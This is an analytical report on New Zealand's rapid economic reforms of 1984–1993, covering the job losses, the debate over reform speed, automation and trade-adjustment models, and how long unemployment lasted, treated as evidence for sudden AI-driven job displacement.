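# New Zealand's rapid reforms of 1984 to 1993 as evidence on sudden job losses from AI

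## What New Zealand changed, and how fast

Between 1984 and 1993 two New Zealand governments, Labour and then National, removed most of the controls the state had used to run the economy since the 1930s. They ended farm subsidies, opened the country to imports, turned government departments into companies and sold many of them, cut welfare benefits and rewrote the law on pay bargaining. Labour's part of the programme is known as Rogernomics, after Roger Douglas, the finance minister who began it. Nearly all of the programme was structural reform, meaning changes to the rules of an economy, such as ending subsidies, import controls or state ownership, rather than changes to public spending or interest rates. In his essay *New Zealand*, the economist Arthur Grimes (2023) calls the scale and pace unprecedented in the country and perhaps anywhere. By his figures, unemployment rose from 4.2% in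 1986 to 11.2% in 1991.

That pace makes the episode relevant to artificial intelligence (AI). If AI removes a large number of jobs within a few years, many people will be looking for work at the same time, and rich countries have seldom gone through this while collecting good statistics. New Zealand's losses came mainly from changes in law and ownership, so the parallel has limits. But the country took a full census in 1986 and another in 1991, with regular employment surveys in between, and researchers have used these records to follow the places and people that lost work.

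### The economy of 1984

For most of the twentieth century New Zealand depended on exports of wool, meat and dairy products, especially to Britain. From 1938, firms needed a licence to import foreign goods, so local factories making the same goods competed only with each other. Willis's *Ten Years of Change in New Zealand Manufacturing Employment* gives car assembly as an example. Foreign makers shipped cars in pieces for New Zealanders to put together, although a finished car delivered to Auckland cost barely more than the kit. Harris and Daldy's *Organisational Adjustment and the Labour Market in New Zealand* attributes the country's exceptionally low post-war unemployment to this protection and to the jobs that government trading departments created and maintained. Many jobs therefore depended on policies that a government could reverse.

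The state also owned many businesses, including the railways, the telephone network, power stations, forests, banks and a winery. According to the Public Service Commission (1998), which oversees government departments, these businesses accounted for 12% of gross domestic product (GDP) and 20% of gross investment, and earned a very low return.

Then the trade that paid for all this weakened. The price of wool collapsed in 1966, Britain joined the European Economic Community in 1973 and bought less of New Zealand's farm produce, and oil became much more expensive. Governments borrowed, paid subsidies and finally froze wages and prices. By 1984, according to Grimes, net government debt had reached 40% of GDP, the budget deficit 6%, and the deficit on trade and other current payments abroad 8%. Inflation was above 12%. The government held the New Zealand dollar at a fixed rate, and investors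 who expected a devaluation moved their money out. The country was running short of foreign currency by the July 1984 election, which Labour won before devaluing the dollar.

### Three phases of reform

*The Long-Run Impact of New Zealand's Structural Reform on Local Communities* (Stillman, Velamuri and Aitken, 2008) divides the reforms into three phases, each lasting about one parliamentary term.

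In the first phase, from 1984 to 1987, Labour opened markets. It lifted controls on foreign exchange and interest rates, and in 1985 it floated the dollar, letting the market set its price. It also abolished state-guaranteed minimum prices for farmers. Grimes notes that farm subsidies had almost gone within two years and that farm prices fell by as much as half. Manufacturers had longer to prepare because the government replaced import licences with tariffs (taxes on imports) and then lowered the tariffs in stages. Licensing could keep a foreign product out altogether, but now importers could bring it in by paying the tariff, so local factories faced foreign competition well before the tariffs had finished falling.

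The same phase brought corporatisation, which turned government departments into state-owned companies that had to earn a profit. The State-Owned Enterprises Act took effect on 1 April 1987, and the companies it created are known as state-owned enterprises, or SOEs. Sources differ on how many there were. The minister in charge spoke of nine new corporations that April, Williams, in *Privatisation (Asset Sales) in New Zealand, 1987-1992*, of 14, and the chronology in Stillman and colleagues of 24. The Post Office, for example, had carried the mail, run the telephones and operated a bank, and ministers had set its prices with social and political aims in mind. The government split it into three companies. Each had a board drawn largely from business, managers who decided how many people to employ, and a duty to be as profitable and efficient as a comparable private firm. If ministers wanted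 a service for social reasons, they were to buy it under contract. Jobs that had existed mainly to keep people in work, or to keep a counter open in a small town, now needed customers or a government contract to pay for them.

From 1987 to 1990 Labour reformed the rest of the state. The State Sector Act of 1988 moved the power to hire staff and set their pay from a central commission to the head of each department. The government also began to sell the new companies, and by 1993 it had raised $13 billion from asset sales.

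The National government elected in 1990 carried out the third phase, in welfare and labour law. It cut benefits in April 1991. The Employment Contracts Act of May 1991 (Brosnan and Walsh, *Plus ça Change*) ended the award system, under which legally binding settlements had fixed minimum pay and conditions across whole occupations. Peetz, in *Multi-employer bargaining in New Zealand*, describes this change as happening overnight. Employers and workers now settled terms firm by firm or person by person, above a few legal minimums.

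The table shows the pace of the main steps. Most dates come from Stillman and colleagues, but those for licences and tariffs come from a list that Willis reprints.

| Change | Date | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| End of foreign exchange controls | 1984 | One step |
| End of farm subsidies | From 1984 | Almost complete within two years |
| Float of the dollar | 1985 | One step |
| End of import licences | 1984–88 | Phased |
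| Tariff cuts, from an average of 28% towards 5% | 1985–92 | Phased |
| Creation of SOEs | 1 April 1987 | One day in law; staff cuts went on for years |
| Sale of state companies | From 1988 | One company at a time |
| Benefit cuts | April 1991 | One step |
| Employment Contracts Act | May 1991 | One step |

### The first of April 1987

State employees could lose their jobs very close to the date a reform took legal effect. In October 1986 the Prime Minister, David Lange, repeated a promise that no forestry worker would be laid off in the move to the new Forestry Corporation. The newspaper report, *P.M. repeats promise on forestry jobs*, also included an official estimate that the corporation might need about 20% fewer wage workers (760 of 3,800) and over 450 fewer salaried staff. The Forest Service ceased to exist in 1987 and its plantations went to the corporation, according to the national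 encyclopedia Te Ara.

Coal miners had less warning. *Rogernomics and Rupture* (Dillon, 2010), a thesis based on the miners' memories, records that in Huntly, a North Island mining town, individual notices were sent 19 days after the announcement of how many jobs would go. More than half of the miners lost their jobs. According to *Huntly workers strike*, a news report from March 1987, the workforce would drop from 922 to 438 on 1 April. On the South Island's west coast, 177 mine employees had a day off to be with their families when letters arrived at their homes offering either a job or redundancy. The letters offered redundancy to 100 of them, according to *Miners today face redundancy notifications*. Economists use the term "displaced workers" for people who lose their jobs because their employer closes or cuts staff.

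The Minister of State Services, Stan Rodger, described the same weeks quite differently. *Drop expected in public servants* (The Press, 1987) reported him as saying that corporatisation had involved 60,000 state servants, of whom more than 40,000 had moved to the three Post Office companies and about 14,000 to other new bodies. He said almost 5,000 had taken voluntary severance, 176 had retired early, and only 63 still had no job. That September he told the same newspaper, in *Minister says no forced job loss* (1987), that compulsory redundancy had proved unnecessary. The letters on the west coast make that hard to accept, but his figures help to date the losses. They imply that about one in twelve of the affected staff left at the changeover, so most of the losses must have come later, when the new companies began to cut jobs. New Zealand Post soon shed 30% of its staff and closed 40% of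 its outlets.

### How many jobs went

Writers on the period often say that the state sector shrank by about three-quarters, from 83,700 workers in 1987 to 21,600 in 1995. The figures come from the economists John Gibson and Richard Harris, by way of Stillman and colleagues, and cover employment in central government trading enterprises, including SOEs. When the state sold a company, all its employees left the count, even those who kept their jobs. Telecom, the telephone company carved out of the Post Office, had around 26,000 staff in 1987 and around 18,000 when the government sold it in 1990, according to Painter (1993), *NZ Telecom's private owners slash jobs*, an article in an activist newspaper. About 8,000 jobs were therefore lost before the sale. The sale then removed the remaining 18,000 from the count, more than a quarter of the whole national fall, although those jobs had only changed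 owner. Many of these workers lost their jobs later as the buyers cut further, but the state figures did not include those losses. Some work also passed to contractors. Harris and Daldy cite the state electricity company, which reduced its own staff and brought in contract workers at times of peak demand. The fall of 62,100 therefore measures how far the state withdrew as an employer, and the number of people it put out of work is unknown but smaller.

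Official business statistics in Willis show that manufacturing employment fell by 24%, from 300,063 jobs in 1987 to 227,354 in 1993. Stillman and colleagues, again citing Gibson and Harris, report a fall of 30% between 1987 and 1989 alone, two-thirds of it through cuts in surviving plants and one-third through closures. If both figures covered all of manufacturing, the sector would have cut some 90,000 jobs in two years and then restored about 17,000 by 1993. That is unlikely, because another series in Willis still shows the equivalent of 236,300 full-time manufacturing workers in 1990. The 30% probably describes a narrower group of plants, so a loss of about a quarter over six years is the safer figure. Losses varied widely by industry. Transport equipment, which includes car assembly, lost 63% of its jobs, clothing and footwear lost 37%, and dairy processing lost 5%.

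Krishnan, Hunter and Goodger, in *Work Trends in New Zealand*, used the census, which gives the widest view, and found 111,500 fewer people in work in 1991 than in 1986. Employment fell by 102,400 in manufacturing and grew slightly in services. The fall is larger than the business statistics show, but the census figures start a year earlier and come from people rather than firms.

Much of the job loss happened quickly. The Labour Department's survey of employers recorded a loss of 80,176 jobs, or 6.8% of the total, in the year to November 1988, as Luke reported in *N.Z. job losses in last year more than 80,000*. The total fell by 33,615 in one quarter of that year. The survey left out farming, fishing, the waterfront and one-person businesses, so it missed any changes in employment on farms that had lost their subsidies.

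A few large employers could account for most of the cuts in a district. Harris and Daldy traced 85.6% of job losses around Hamilton, a North Island city, in 1988–90 to 24 organisations. Their figure covers only employers with more than ten workers, and it does not describe the country as a whole. It is also a gross figure, so it counts jobs cut without subtracting those created elsewhere.

### Measuring a shock

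Three rates describe what happens to people after cuts like these. The employment rate is the share of people of a given age who have a job. The participation rate is the share who either have a job or are looking for one, and these people together make up the labour force. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force without a job. The three fit together:

employment rate = participation rate × (1 − unemployment rate)

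The employment rate, the share of adults who have jobs, is a better guide to how many jobs a place has lost than the unemployment rate, which leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. In a town of 100 adults where 70 work and 5 are looking, participation is 75% and unemployment is 5 in 75, or 6.7%. If 10 workers lose their jobs and all of them look for new ones, unemployment rises to 20%. If half of them stop looking, it rises only to 14.3%. The employment rate falls from 70% to 60% either way.

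Many New Zealanders were borderline cases under these definitions. In the September quarter of 1987, according to the newspaper report *Too early to predict employment growth*, the official survey found 63,000 unemployed and another 50,300 who were jobless but did not meet the test for unemployment. The Labour Department's register of job seekers gave a different total because it used looser criteria. Krishnan and colleagues found that labour force participation among men aged 55 to 59 dropped from 84.7% in 1986 to 74.9% in 1991. Studies limited to ages 25 to 54 cannot capture this drop. Stillman and colleagues use that range to exclude students and people close to retirement.

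The number of jobs lost is only part of what makes a shock abrupt. Firms close and people change jobs in any year, but trouble starts when jobs disappear faster than the people who held them can find others. That depends on how much notice workers get, how many of their neighbours are also looking, and whether other employers are hiring. All three conditions were bad in New Zealand in the late 1980s. A Huntly miner had less than three weeks' notice, half the workers at his pit were in the same position, and the factories that might once have hired him were also cutting staff. The episode is also a fairly good test of the effects of sudden job losses, because the dates of the reforms are known and the losses were very uneven across the country. Researchers can therefore compare badly hit districts with others before and after the reforms.

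Other pressures on employment coincided with the reforms, which weakens the test. Stillman and colleagues note that conditions mostly improved between 1984 and 1986 and that the harm began to appear from 1987, by which time the government was also restricting spending and the money supply to reduce inflation. Krishnan and colleagues blame both restructuring and recession for the fall in employment. Harris and Daldy blame mainly restructuring and argue that the business cycle alone did not cause the rise in unemployment. The disagreement affects what the reforms can show about the speed of job losses, because displaced workers may wait a long time for new jobs in a recession, when few firms are hiring, even if their old jobs disappeared gradually.

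## Three views on reforming at speed

New Zealanders who agree on what happened to jobs after 1987 still disagree about whether the government should have moved so fast. Roger Douglas and his allies argue that speed made the reforms possible, and that unemployment rose because the Labour government stopped before reforming the labour market. Critics answer that the government put people out of work far faster than employers could hire them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and some New Zealand officials worry less about pace than about how little support people had after losing their jobs.

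### The case for speed

*Timeless Wisdom* (Douglas, 2023), a reprint of Douglas's January 1990 article for the Wall Street Journal, lists ten principles for a government that wants to reform an economy and stay in office. They include recruiting able politicians and managers, trusting the public with the facts, and showing no doubt on television. The principles about pace are to reform in "quantum leaps", move fast, keep going until the programme is complete, and be consistent enough that people believe it will last.

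Douglas argues that a reform does its harm at once, while its benefits take years. A government that removes one protection at a time therefore meets organised resistance at every step and has few benefits to point to in its defence. In his words, "the interest groups will have time to mobilize and drag you down". He even says that it is impossible to go too fast.

Douglas also wanted to bundle reforms, so that a group that lost from one gained from another. Farmers lost their subsidies almost at once, but tariff cuts partly compensated them by lowering the price of goods they bought. In his 1996 lecture *New Zealand's remarkable reforms*, Don Brash, the governor of the central bank for much of this period, recalls that farmers pressed for faster tariff cuts, and that farmers and manufacturers both called for lower public spending to bring down interest rates and the exchange rate. In a later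 speech on the Labour government, Douglas said that, in general, once a group had lost its own privileges for good, it went after the privileges of others that were raising its costs.

Some critics accept part of the diagnosis. Easton's *Economic and Other Ideas Behind the New Zealand Reforms* (1994) describes how the National government before 1984 slowed changes that would have hurt the farmers and rural businesses whose support it needed. But the history of car tariffs is evidence against any general rule that slow reform stalls. According to Brash's *New Zealand's economic reforms* (1998), the tariff on motor vehicles was 55% in 1981 and fell gradually until the 1998 budget abolished it. There was almost no political debate, although the four remaining assembly plants closed as a result. The phased reform survived several changes of government, but it took 17 years, which Douglas might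 cite as an argument for moving faster.

The argument about credibility is more economic than political. A factory owner who has relied on import licences can re-equip for open competition or wait and lobby. Re-equipping pays only if protection does not return. An owner who thinks it might will wait, and the firm and its workers will then face the change later and less prepared. Douglas calls these avoidable costs and blames them on governments that waver.

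Brash gives the example of the Shipping Corporation. Ministers had said for some time that they would let state-owned enterprises fail, but few people believed them until late 1988, when the corporation came close to failing and the government refused to rescue it. The directors re-registered the ships in Hong Kong and gave the New Zealand sailors four hours to accept smaller crews, while Filipino replacements waited in sight on the wharf. The company became profitable again and the government sold it. The refusal made the policy credible to every other state company.

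Credibility depends on whether people believe a reform will be completed, and they can believe that of a slow reform too. Douglas himself recommends publishing the timetable when a reform comes in stages. In his later speech he says early notice of the tariff cuts and the new goods and services tax let people know how long they had to adjust. Speed adds some protection against the next election, which in New Zealand is never more than about three years away, because a finished reform is harder to reverse than a promised one.

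Giving notice is hard to reconcile with another of Douglas's principles, that opponents "find a rapidly moving target much harder to hit". He has since told the NZ Herald that no government published as much as his did before reforming. Brash is franker about how hard it is to give notice. Labour promised before the 1984 election not to means-test the state pension, then introduced a surcharge that in effect did so, and he doubts that a party could have won office if it had announced the surcharge beforehand. Voters can punish a broken promise at the next election, but that does not restore the time lost by a forestry worker who did not look for another job because David Lange had promised that there would be no layoffs.

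On unemployment, advocates of speed argue that New Zealand moved too slowly in the labour market, the market that mattered most to the unemployed. The Labour government opened finance and trade and restructured the state, but it left the award system largely in place while demand for many workers was falling. Employers who might have hired redundant workers at a lower wage could not legally pay less than the award. Brash argues that continued rapid growth in wages and public spending in the late 1980s made the recession of the early 1990s worse. Kasper's *Free to work* (1996), an Australian study of the 1991 Employment Contracts Act, treats the Act as the capstone of the reform programme and credits it, along with the other reforms, with the job growth that followed.

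Several of these writers accept some criticism of the order of the reforms. In *Economic Reform in New Zealand 1984-95*, probably the best-known academic defence of the programme, Evans, Grimes and Wilkinson (1996) concede that a different sequence might have produced better results. Brash, in his 1998 speech, finds it plausible that freeing finance first, while fighting inflation and leaving wages alone, pushed up the exchange rate and held back industries that should have been growing. He doubts that the extra cost was large, though he admits he cannot prove it, and says governments have to reform when politics allows. He ends by conceding that continuous small improvements may be the only way to avoid the need for dramatic change every so often.

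### The case for going slower

Hazledine and Quiggin (2005), in *No More Free Beer Tomorrow?*, argue that the realistic alternative to the rapid reforms was to continue the gradual reform already under way. New Zealand already had a free-trade agreement with Australia and had deregulated its internal freight. They call it a straw man to compare the reforms with keeping the controls of 1984, as defenders often do. They measure the pace of reform using a list of 104 reforms made between 1984 and 1991, of which 65 were complete or well advanced by the end of 1988.

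Supporters of rapid reform often say that nobody jumps a ravine in two bounds. Hazledine and Quiggin reply that someone who has had no time to prepare or practise may not clear it in one. They say a cautious reformer would have changed labour law first, so that firms could adapt, then opened the country to import competition, and lifted controls on money and foreign exchange last. New Zealand did almost the reverse, and its manufacturers lost their protection while interest rates and the dollar were high. Brash finds a similar criticism plausible. The two camps therefore agree that the sequence was poor, but they disagree about the speed and about the labour law itself, which Hazledine and Quiggin regard as an attack on unions.

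They also doubt that haste explains all of New Zealand's shortfall against Australia, though they think it conceivably could. Australia reformed more gradually and, in their view, did better. They direct much of their criticism at the theory behind the reforms, which assumed that people at work pursue only their own interests.

In their account of Australia's reforms, the government bargained with the unions over wages and drew up plans for steel, cars and clothing that reduced protection in stages. This consultation won consent for those reforms, but it also let interest groups block a goods and services tax in the 1980s, when a summit of the main groups failed to agree on one. New Zealand introduced its own in 1986.

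*Did the reforms work?*, a 1997 book review by Dalziel, gives the clearest account of the argument about the labour market itself. It describes two schools of economists. One held that low unemployment before the reforms had been an illusion, since the railways and the Forestry Service employed people who produced little. It expected those workers to improve their skills and move to better jobs, leaving unemployment no higher than before. The other school thought it foolish to hit the economy with one shock after another for more than five years, because people who are out of work for a long time lose skills, and unemployment then stays high after the shocks have ended. Dalziel sees no contradiction between the two. But the second school was worried about shocks to total spending, such as tight money and budget cuts, which a slower timetable for corporatisation would not have prevented.

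### A queue for jobs

How much pace matters depends on how people get back into work. Suppose 10,000 workers will lose their jobs, either all at once or evenly over several years.

Assume first that each jobless worker has the same chance of finding a job in any month, however many others are looking, and waits two years on average. Total joblessness is then 10,000 × 2 = 20,000 person-years, where one person-year is one person out of work for a year. Spreading the losses over ten years lowers the peak number out of work, but the total stays at 20,000 person-years.

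Now assume instead that employers can hire only 1,000 of these workers a year. If all 10,000 lose their jobs on the same day, the queue takes ten years to clear. It averages 5,000 people over that time, which comes to 50,000 person-years. If 1,000 lose their jobs each year, the year's vacancies absorb the year's losses and almost nobody waits. For losses spread over T years, up to ten, the total is:

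person-years of joblessness = 50,000 − (5,000 × T)

| Years over which the jobs go | Fixed rate: total person-years | Fixed rate: most people out of work at once | Limited hiring: total person-years | Limited hiring: most people out of work at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 20,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | about 6,300 | 40,000 | 8,000 |
| 5 | 20,000 | about 3,700 | 25,000 | 5,000 |
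| 10 | 20,000 | about 2,000 | almost none | almost none |

Even with limited hiring, the slow timetable does not get anyone into a new job sooner, because employers take on 1,000 people a year either way. It avoids 50,000 person-years of joblessness by keeping people in their old jobs, so the benefit depends on what those jobs were worth. An overstaffed railway still moved some freight and kept its workers in practice, but it also needed money from taxpayers. With a fixed job-finding rate, delay looks much worse, because it postpones each worker's new job by five years on average without reducing joblessness.

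Advocates of speed can also question the limit of 1,000. Reform frees workers and land and makes imports cheaper, all of which new firms may need, and lower pay may lead employers to hire more people. If rapid reform raised hiring enough, the sudden case would clear sooner than in the table. The limit could also fall, because people without wages spend less in local shops, which then hire fewer people.

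Lost skills and savings make each year out of work more harmful. When hiring is limited, they can also lengthen the queue for jobs, since employers may pass over people who have been out of work for years. But these losses alone don't favour slower reform, because if the rate at which unemployed people find jobs is fixed, each person waits just as long whether reform is fast or slow. Slower change then helps only if people can use the extra time to save, retrain or look for work while they are still earning.

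### When slower is better in theory

Two recent models support delay on the basis of that last point, and neither includes a queue. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) models an economy with two occupations, one of which firms can automate. Automation lowers pay in that occupation. Its workers get chances to move to the other one at a fixed rate, may spend time unemployed or retraining, and then earn somewhat less than the workers already there because some of their skills do not carry over. Their income therefore drops and later partly recovers. They would like to borrow against the recovery, but lenders will not lend them enough.

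Because of this, a dollar in the first few years is worth more to them than to other people. Economists express the value today of an extra dollar received in year t as:

e^(−ρt) × u′(c in year t) ÷ u′(c today)

Here ρ measures impatience and u′(c) is the value of one more dollar to someone who spends c. Suppose for simplicity that this value is inversely proportional to spending. Before allowing for impatience, a displaced worker who can spend $60 today and will spend $90 in five years values an extra dollar in five years at 60/90 of a dollar today, or 67 cents. Someone whose spending is steady values it at a full dollar. Firms discount future profits at the market interest rate, which reflects how people who are not short of money value future income. Firms therefore give too little weight to the income that displaced workers lose early on, and they automate too much.

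The result depends on both obstacles. If people could change occupation instantly, their loss would be permanent from the start and they would have no later recovery to borrow against. If they could borrow freely, the timing of their income would not matter. With both obstacles, a temporary tax on automation can improve efficiency even if the government does not care about inequality.

In a version of their model fitted to American data, Beraja and Zorzi find that the best policy slows automation so that it takes 22 years to get halfway instead of 16. The tax starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and is close to zero by year 25. Workers in the automated occupation gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, other workers and later generations lose slightly, and the overall gain is 0.20%. In an earlier version of the paper, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) estimated an overall gain of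 4%. Because the estimate fell by a factor of twenty, it is weak support for any particular speed, although both versions find that slowing automation brings an overall gain.

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, apply a similar idea to trade reform, which brings it closer to New Zealand. Workers in a newly exposed industry leave it at a constant rate α, so the share still there after t years is e^(−αt). The best temporary tariff is the sum, over all groups of workers, of three factors multiplied together:

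(group's wages ÷ spending on imports) × (extra social value of a dollar to the group) × (how far imports lower its pay)

As people leave the exposed industry, fewer of them benefit from the tariff, so it should fall towards zero. How fast it should fall depends heavily on α, the rate at which workers leave. Colombia cut effective tariffs by 37.5% in two years from 1990. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that workers there moved at about 3% a year, a rate that would leave 74% still in the exposed industries after ten years. They conclude that tariffs should still have been at a quarter of their original level in 2000. Colombia's actual speed, they find, would have made sense only if workers had moved at about 20% a year, which would leave 14% after ten years.

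The model also supports part of Douglas's argument. If people decide how hard to look for new work partly by comparing wages, protecting the old industry makes them less likely to leave. The best tariff then still starts high, but the government should remove it sooner. Lehr and Restrepo also note that keeping a tariff for a while and then phasing it out is equivalent to announcing the reform in advance, so that people can save and move. Douglas's published timetable has the same purpose.

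They distinguish temporarily taxing a technology from slowing its invention. A temporary tax raises revenue, and a small one does little damage to production. Slower invention helps displaced workers in the same way, but it wastes output from the start and raises no money. They find no gain from slower invention in either case they examine, American automation or Chinese imports. This distinction makes the model hard to apply to all of New Zealand's reforms. A tariff earns revenue while it lasts, whereas the state coal business, according to Brash, had lost money in each of the 20 years to 1986, and a government with a large deficit would have had to keep funding it during a gradual reform. The theory most clearly supports phasing out tariffs, as New Zealand did, and is less clear about the mines and the railways.

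In Beraja and Zorzi's model, workers leave because their pay falls and no employer dismisses anyone, which is very different from what happened to the Huntly miners with their 19 days. Involuntary job loss would add another source of inefficiency, so the model may understate the harm in places like Huntly. Neither model includes lobbying, and both assume that the government keeps to its chosen path. Douglas's central argument is that a real government would not be able to keep to it.

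### The case for cushioning

Under both models, the argument for delay disappears if the government can pay displaced workers directly. Beraja and Zorzi show that large enough payments to the right people would remove the borrowing problem, and firms could then automate at full speed. Lehr and Restrepo reach the same conclusion for trade. With such payments, a government can change the rules in a day and let household incomes adjust over years.

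The OECD and the New Zealand officials who have favoured earnings insurance hold roughly this position. New Zealand law gave workers no general right to redundancy pay, and the unemployment benefit was a flat amount regardless of previous earnings. A skilled worker with a mortgage could therefore lose most of the household's income within weeks, unless an award or a negotiated settlement provided something better. Slower reform would have postponed that loss for some people, while insurance would have reduced it for everyone who lost a job, including those whose employers would have failed under any policy.

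Dalziel's main objection is that the reforms left some people plainly worse off, which also has little to do with speed. Economists usually recommend a change without reservation only if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The standard remedy is to compensate those who lose. Douglas accepted this principle and wanted each package to offset a group's losses with gains elsewhere, but gains such as cheaper imports do little to compensate someone who has just lost a wage. He also says that protecting low-income families from the new goods and services tax was vital to its acceptance.

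In practice, it is hard to identify the right people to compensate. Lehr and Restrepo cite Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports. Officials must certify that trade caused each loss, and payments under the programme rose by less than one cent for every dollar of earnings lost to Chinese competition. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that wage supplements would need to give the average affected worker about $20,000 to match the benefit of slowing automation, at a total cost far above that programme's budget. Insurance against redundancy from any cause would not require officials to certify the cause, because a letter from the employer is enough proof, but it would still be expensive, and its cost would be highest in the years when a sudden reform was reducing tax revenue.

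The value of cushioning also depends on whether workers have to queue for jobs. In the example with a fixed job-finding rate, a scheme that pays for six months would cover about 22% of all the time people spend out of work. If all 10,000 workers lose their jobs at once and employers can hire only 1,000 people a year, it would cover about 10%, and most workers would use up their payments with years still to wait. Pace matters less than cushioning only if most people find work before their payments end.

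One recent model suggests that insurance could also affect how many jobs disappear. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), firms automate more than is good for the economy as a whole, and a tax on profits does not reduce this. A firm that keeps a fixed share (1 − t) of its profit still does best by making the choice that maximises its profit before tax. Handing the revenue to everyone in equal payments leaves that choice unchanged. Spending it on insurance for displaced workers does reduce the excess automation, though a profit tax is only one way to pay for that insurance.

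### Where the views part on the facts

Much of the disagreement is about values, such as how much hardship a higher national income can justify. But the three views also rest on different beliefs about what happened, and researchers can check several of those beliefs against New Zealand's records.

1. Did people find work more slowly as more of them were looking? The case for going slower depends heavily on this. A recession would also slow hiring, so the evidence has to separate the two.
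2. Did workers and towns recover once employers were hiring again? If unemployment simply passed, the cost of speed was large but temporary. If people stayed out of work or on lower pay for decades, a quick start to the benefits is a much weaker defence.
3. Did unemployment fall in the 1990s because of the Employment Contracts Act, or because spending recovered? Brash and Kasper need the law to have made a substantial difference.
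4. Did gradual reforms stall? New Zealand ended farm subsidies almost at once and cut tariffs over many years, while Australia moved more slowly in general. If the gradual programmes were completed with less damage, Douglas's argument about interest groups loses much of its force.
5. Did workers who had notice, redundancy pay or retraining do better than similar workers who had none? If they did not, cushioning may still have been fair, but it would not have shortened anyone's time out of work.

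## How long unemployment stayed high

New Zealand's unemployment rate was 4.0% in 1987, the year the state-owned enterprises began work. It reached 10.3% in 1991 and 1992 and did not return to 4% until 2004. These figures come from Statistics New Zealand's quarterly Household Labour Force Survey, which began in late 1985. Perry and Maloney's *Economic Evaluation of Three New Zealand Active Labour Market Programmes* reprints the survey's annual averages for people aged 15 and over up to 1997. For later years, *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics* in FRED, an American central bank's database, gives OECD figures for ages 15 to 64, which run slightly higher.

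| Year | Ages 15 and over (%) | Ages 15–64 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| 1987 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 1988 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| 1989 | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| 1990 | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| 1991 | 10.3 | 10.7 |
| 1992 | 10.3 | 10.8 |
| 1993 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 1994 | 8.1 | 8.5 |
| 1995 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| 1996 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| 1997 | 6.6 | 6.9 |
| 1998 | – | 7.8 |
| 1999 | – | 7.1 |
| 2000 | – | 6.2 |
| 2001 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| 2002 | – | 5.4 |
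| 2003 | – | 4.8 |
| 2004 | 3.9 | 4.1 |

The 2001 and 2004 figures in the first column come from *Unemployment*, the Ministry of Social Development's page of official indicators. Annual averages smooth out the worst months. Irvine, in *The Transition to Employment*, puts the peak at 11.1% in 1992, when more than 180,000 people were unemployed.

By 1996, four years after the peak, the unemployment rate had fallen by 4.2 percentage points, reversing two-thirds of the rise. The last third took another eight years, partly because of a second downturn. *Gross Labour Market Flows in New Zealand* (Silverstone and Bell, 2011) dates a separate period of stagnation from mid-1997 to early 1998, and unemployment reached 7.8% in 1998. The effects of the original shock therefore lasted longer than the four years to 1996, but less than the full 17 years from 1987 to 2004.

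If unemployment had stayed at its 1987 rate of 4%, New Zealand would have had roughly 640,000 fewer person-years of unemployment between 1988 and 1997. About 44% of this excess came after 1992. The estimate adds up the amounts by which each year's rate exceeded 4%, which total 37.7 percentage points, and applies the sum to a labour force of about 1.7 million. Economists who thought that overstaffed railways and forests had kept unemployment artificially low would choose a higher baseline and get a smaller total.

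### Who stayed unemployed

An unemployment rate of 10% can mean that many people are out of work briefly or that fewer people are out of work for years. In New Zealand, long spells of unemployment became more common. According to the Ministry of Social Development, the share of unemployed people who had been out of work for six months or more rose from 23% in 1986 to 53% in 1992, and did not return to 23% until 2004.

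Irvine's figures show that long-term unemployment grew much faster than total unemployment. In the year to March 1987, about 4,600 people had been unemployed for more than a year. Six years later there were 51,500, an elevenfold rise, while total unemployment had grown by a factor of 2.6. The number unemployed for more than three years rose from 8,000 in the year to March 1992 to 11,900 two years later, even as the national unemployment rate fell from its peak.

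Unemployment also differed widely between groups, according to the ministry's figures. The ministry's revised national rates for 1986 and 1992 differ from those in the first table by 0.1 percentage points.

| Group | 1986 (%) | 1991 or 1992 (%) | 2004 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.1 | 10.4 | 3.9 |
| European | 3.3 | 7.9 | 2.8 |
| Māori | 11.3 | 25.4 | 8.8 |
| Pacific peoples | 6.6 | 28.0 | 7.4 |
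| Ages 15–24 | 7.9 | 18.8 | 9.3 |
| Ages 25–44 | 3.1 | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| Ages 45–64 | 1.8 | 6.1 | 2.3 |

Before most of the job losses began, the unemployment rate for Māori, the country's indigenous people, was already higher than the national rate would be at its peak. At the worst point, a quarter of the Māori labour force was unemployed. The rate for Pacific peoples, many of them migrants from the Pacific Islands and their children, more than quadrupled in five years and was still above its 1986 level in 2004. Honey (2001), in *New Zealand Jobs, 1976*, attributes much of this to the industries where the two groups worked. Both were over-represented in the secondary sector, which includes manufacturing and construction and lost 96,000 jobs between the 1986 and 1996 censuses.

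Unemployment among young people was still above its 1986 level after the national rate had fallen below its own. In 2004 the overall rate was lower than in 1986, but the rate in each of the three age groups was higher. This was possible because the labour force had grown older, and older workers have lower unemployment. According to later figures from the Ministry of Social Development, unemployment among people aged 15 to 24 was 9.6% in 2006, up from 7.9% in 1986.

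Honey found 134,556 fewer full-time workers aged 15 to 24 in 1996 than in 1986, more than the net fall across all ages. Some of these young people had stayed in education, so the figure is not a count of lost jobs. The largest generation in New Zealand's history, born around 1970, also reached working age in the late 1980s, just as employers were cutting staff. Few of them would have been counted in redundancy figures, because they had not yet had jobs.

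### Outside the unemployment count

The unemployment rate leaves out people who are outside the labour force. Silverstone and Gorbey report in *Unemployment Dynamics in New Zealand 1985-1994* that this group grew by 150,000, or 20%, between 1985 and 1994. It includes students, parents at home and retired people, and it would have grown somewhat with the population, so only part of the increase can be people who had given up looking for work.

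The size of that part is uncertain. Silverstone and Gorbey found that unemployed people became less likely to stop looking for work during the slump, although unemployed women became more likely to. But unemployment had grown so much that the number of people who stopped looking each quarter still rose, in Irvine's sample from an average of 15,000 in 1986–90 to 26,900 in 1990–93. Pool, Baxendine and colleagues (2006), in *New Zealand Regions, 1986-2001*, made their own estimate of discouragement and concluded that it was probably more common than the narrow official definitions indicated.

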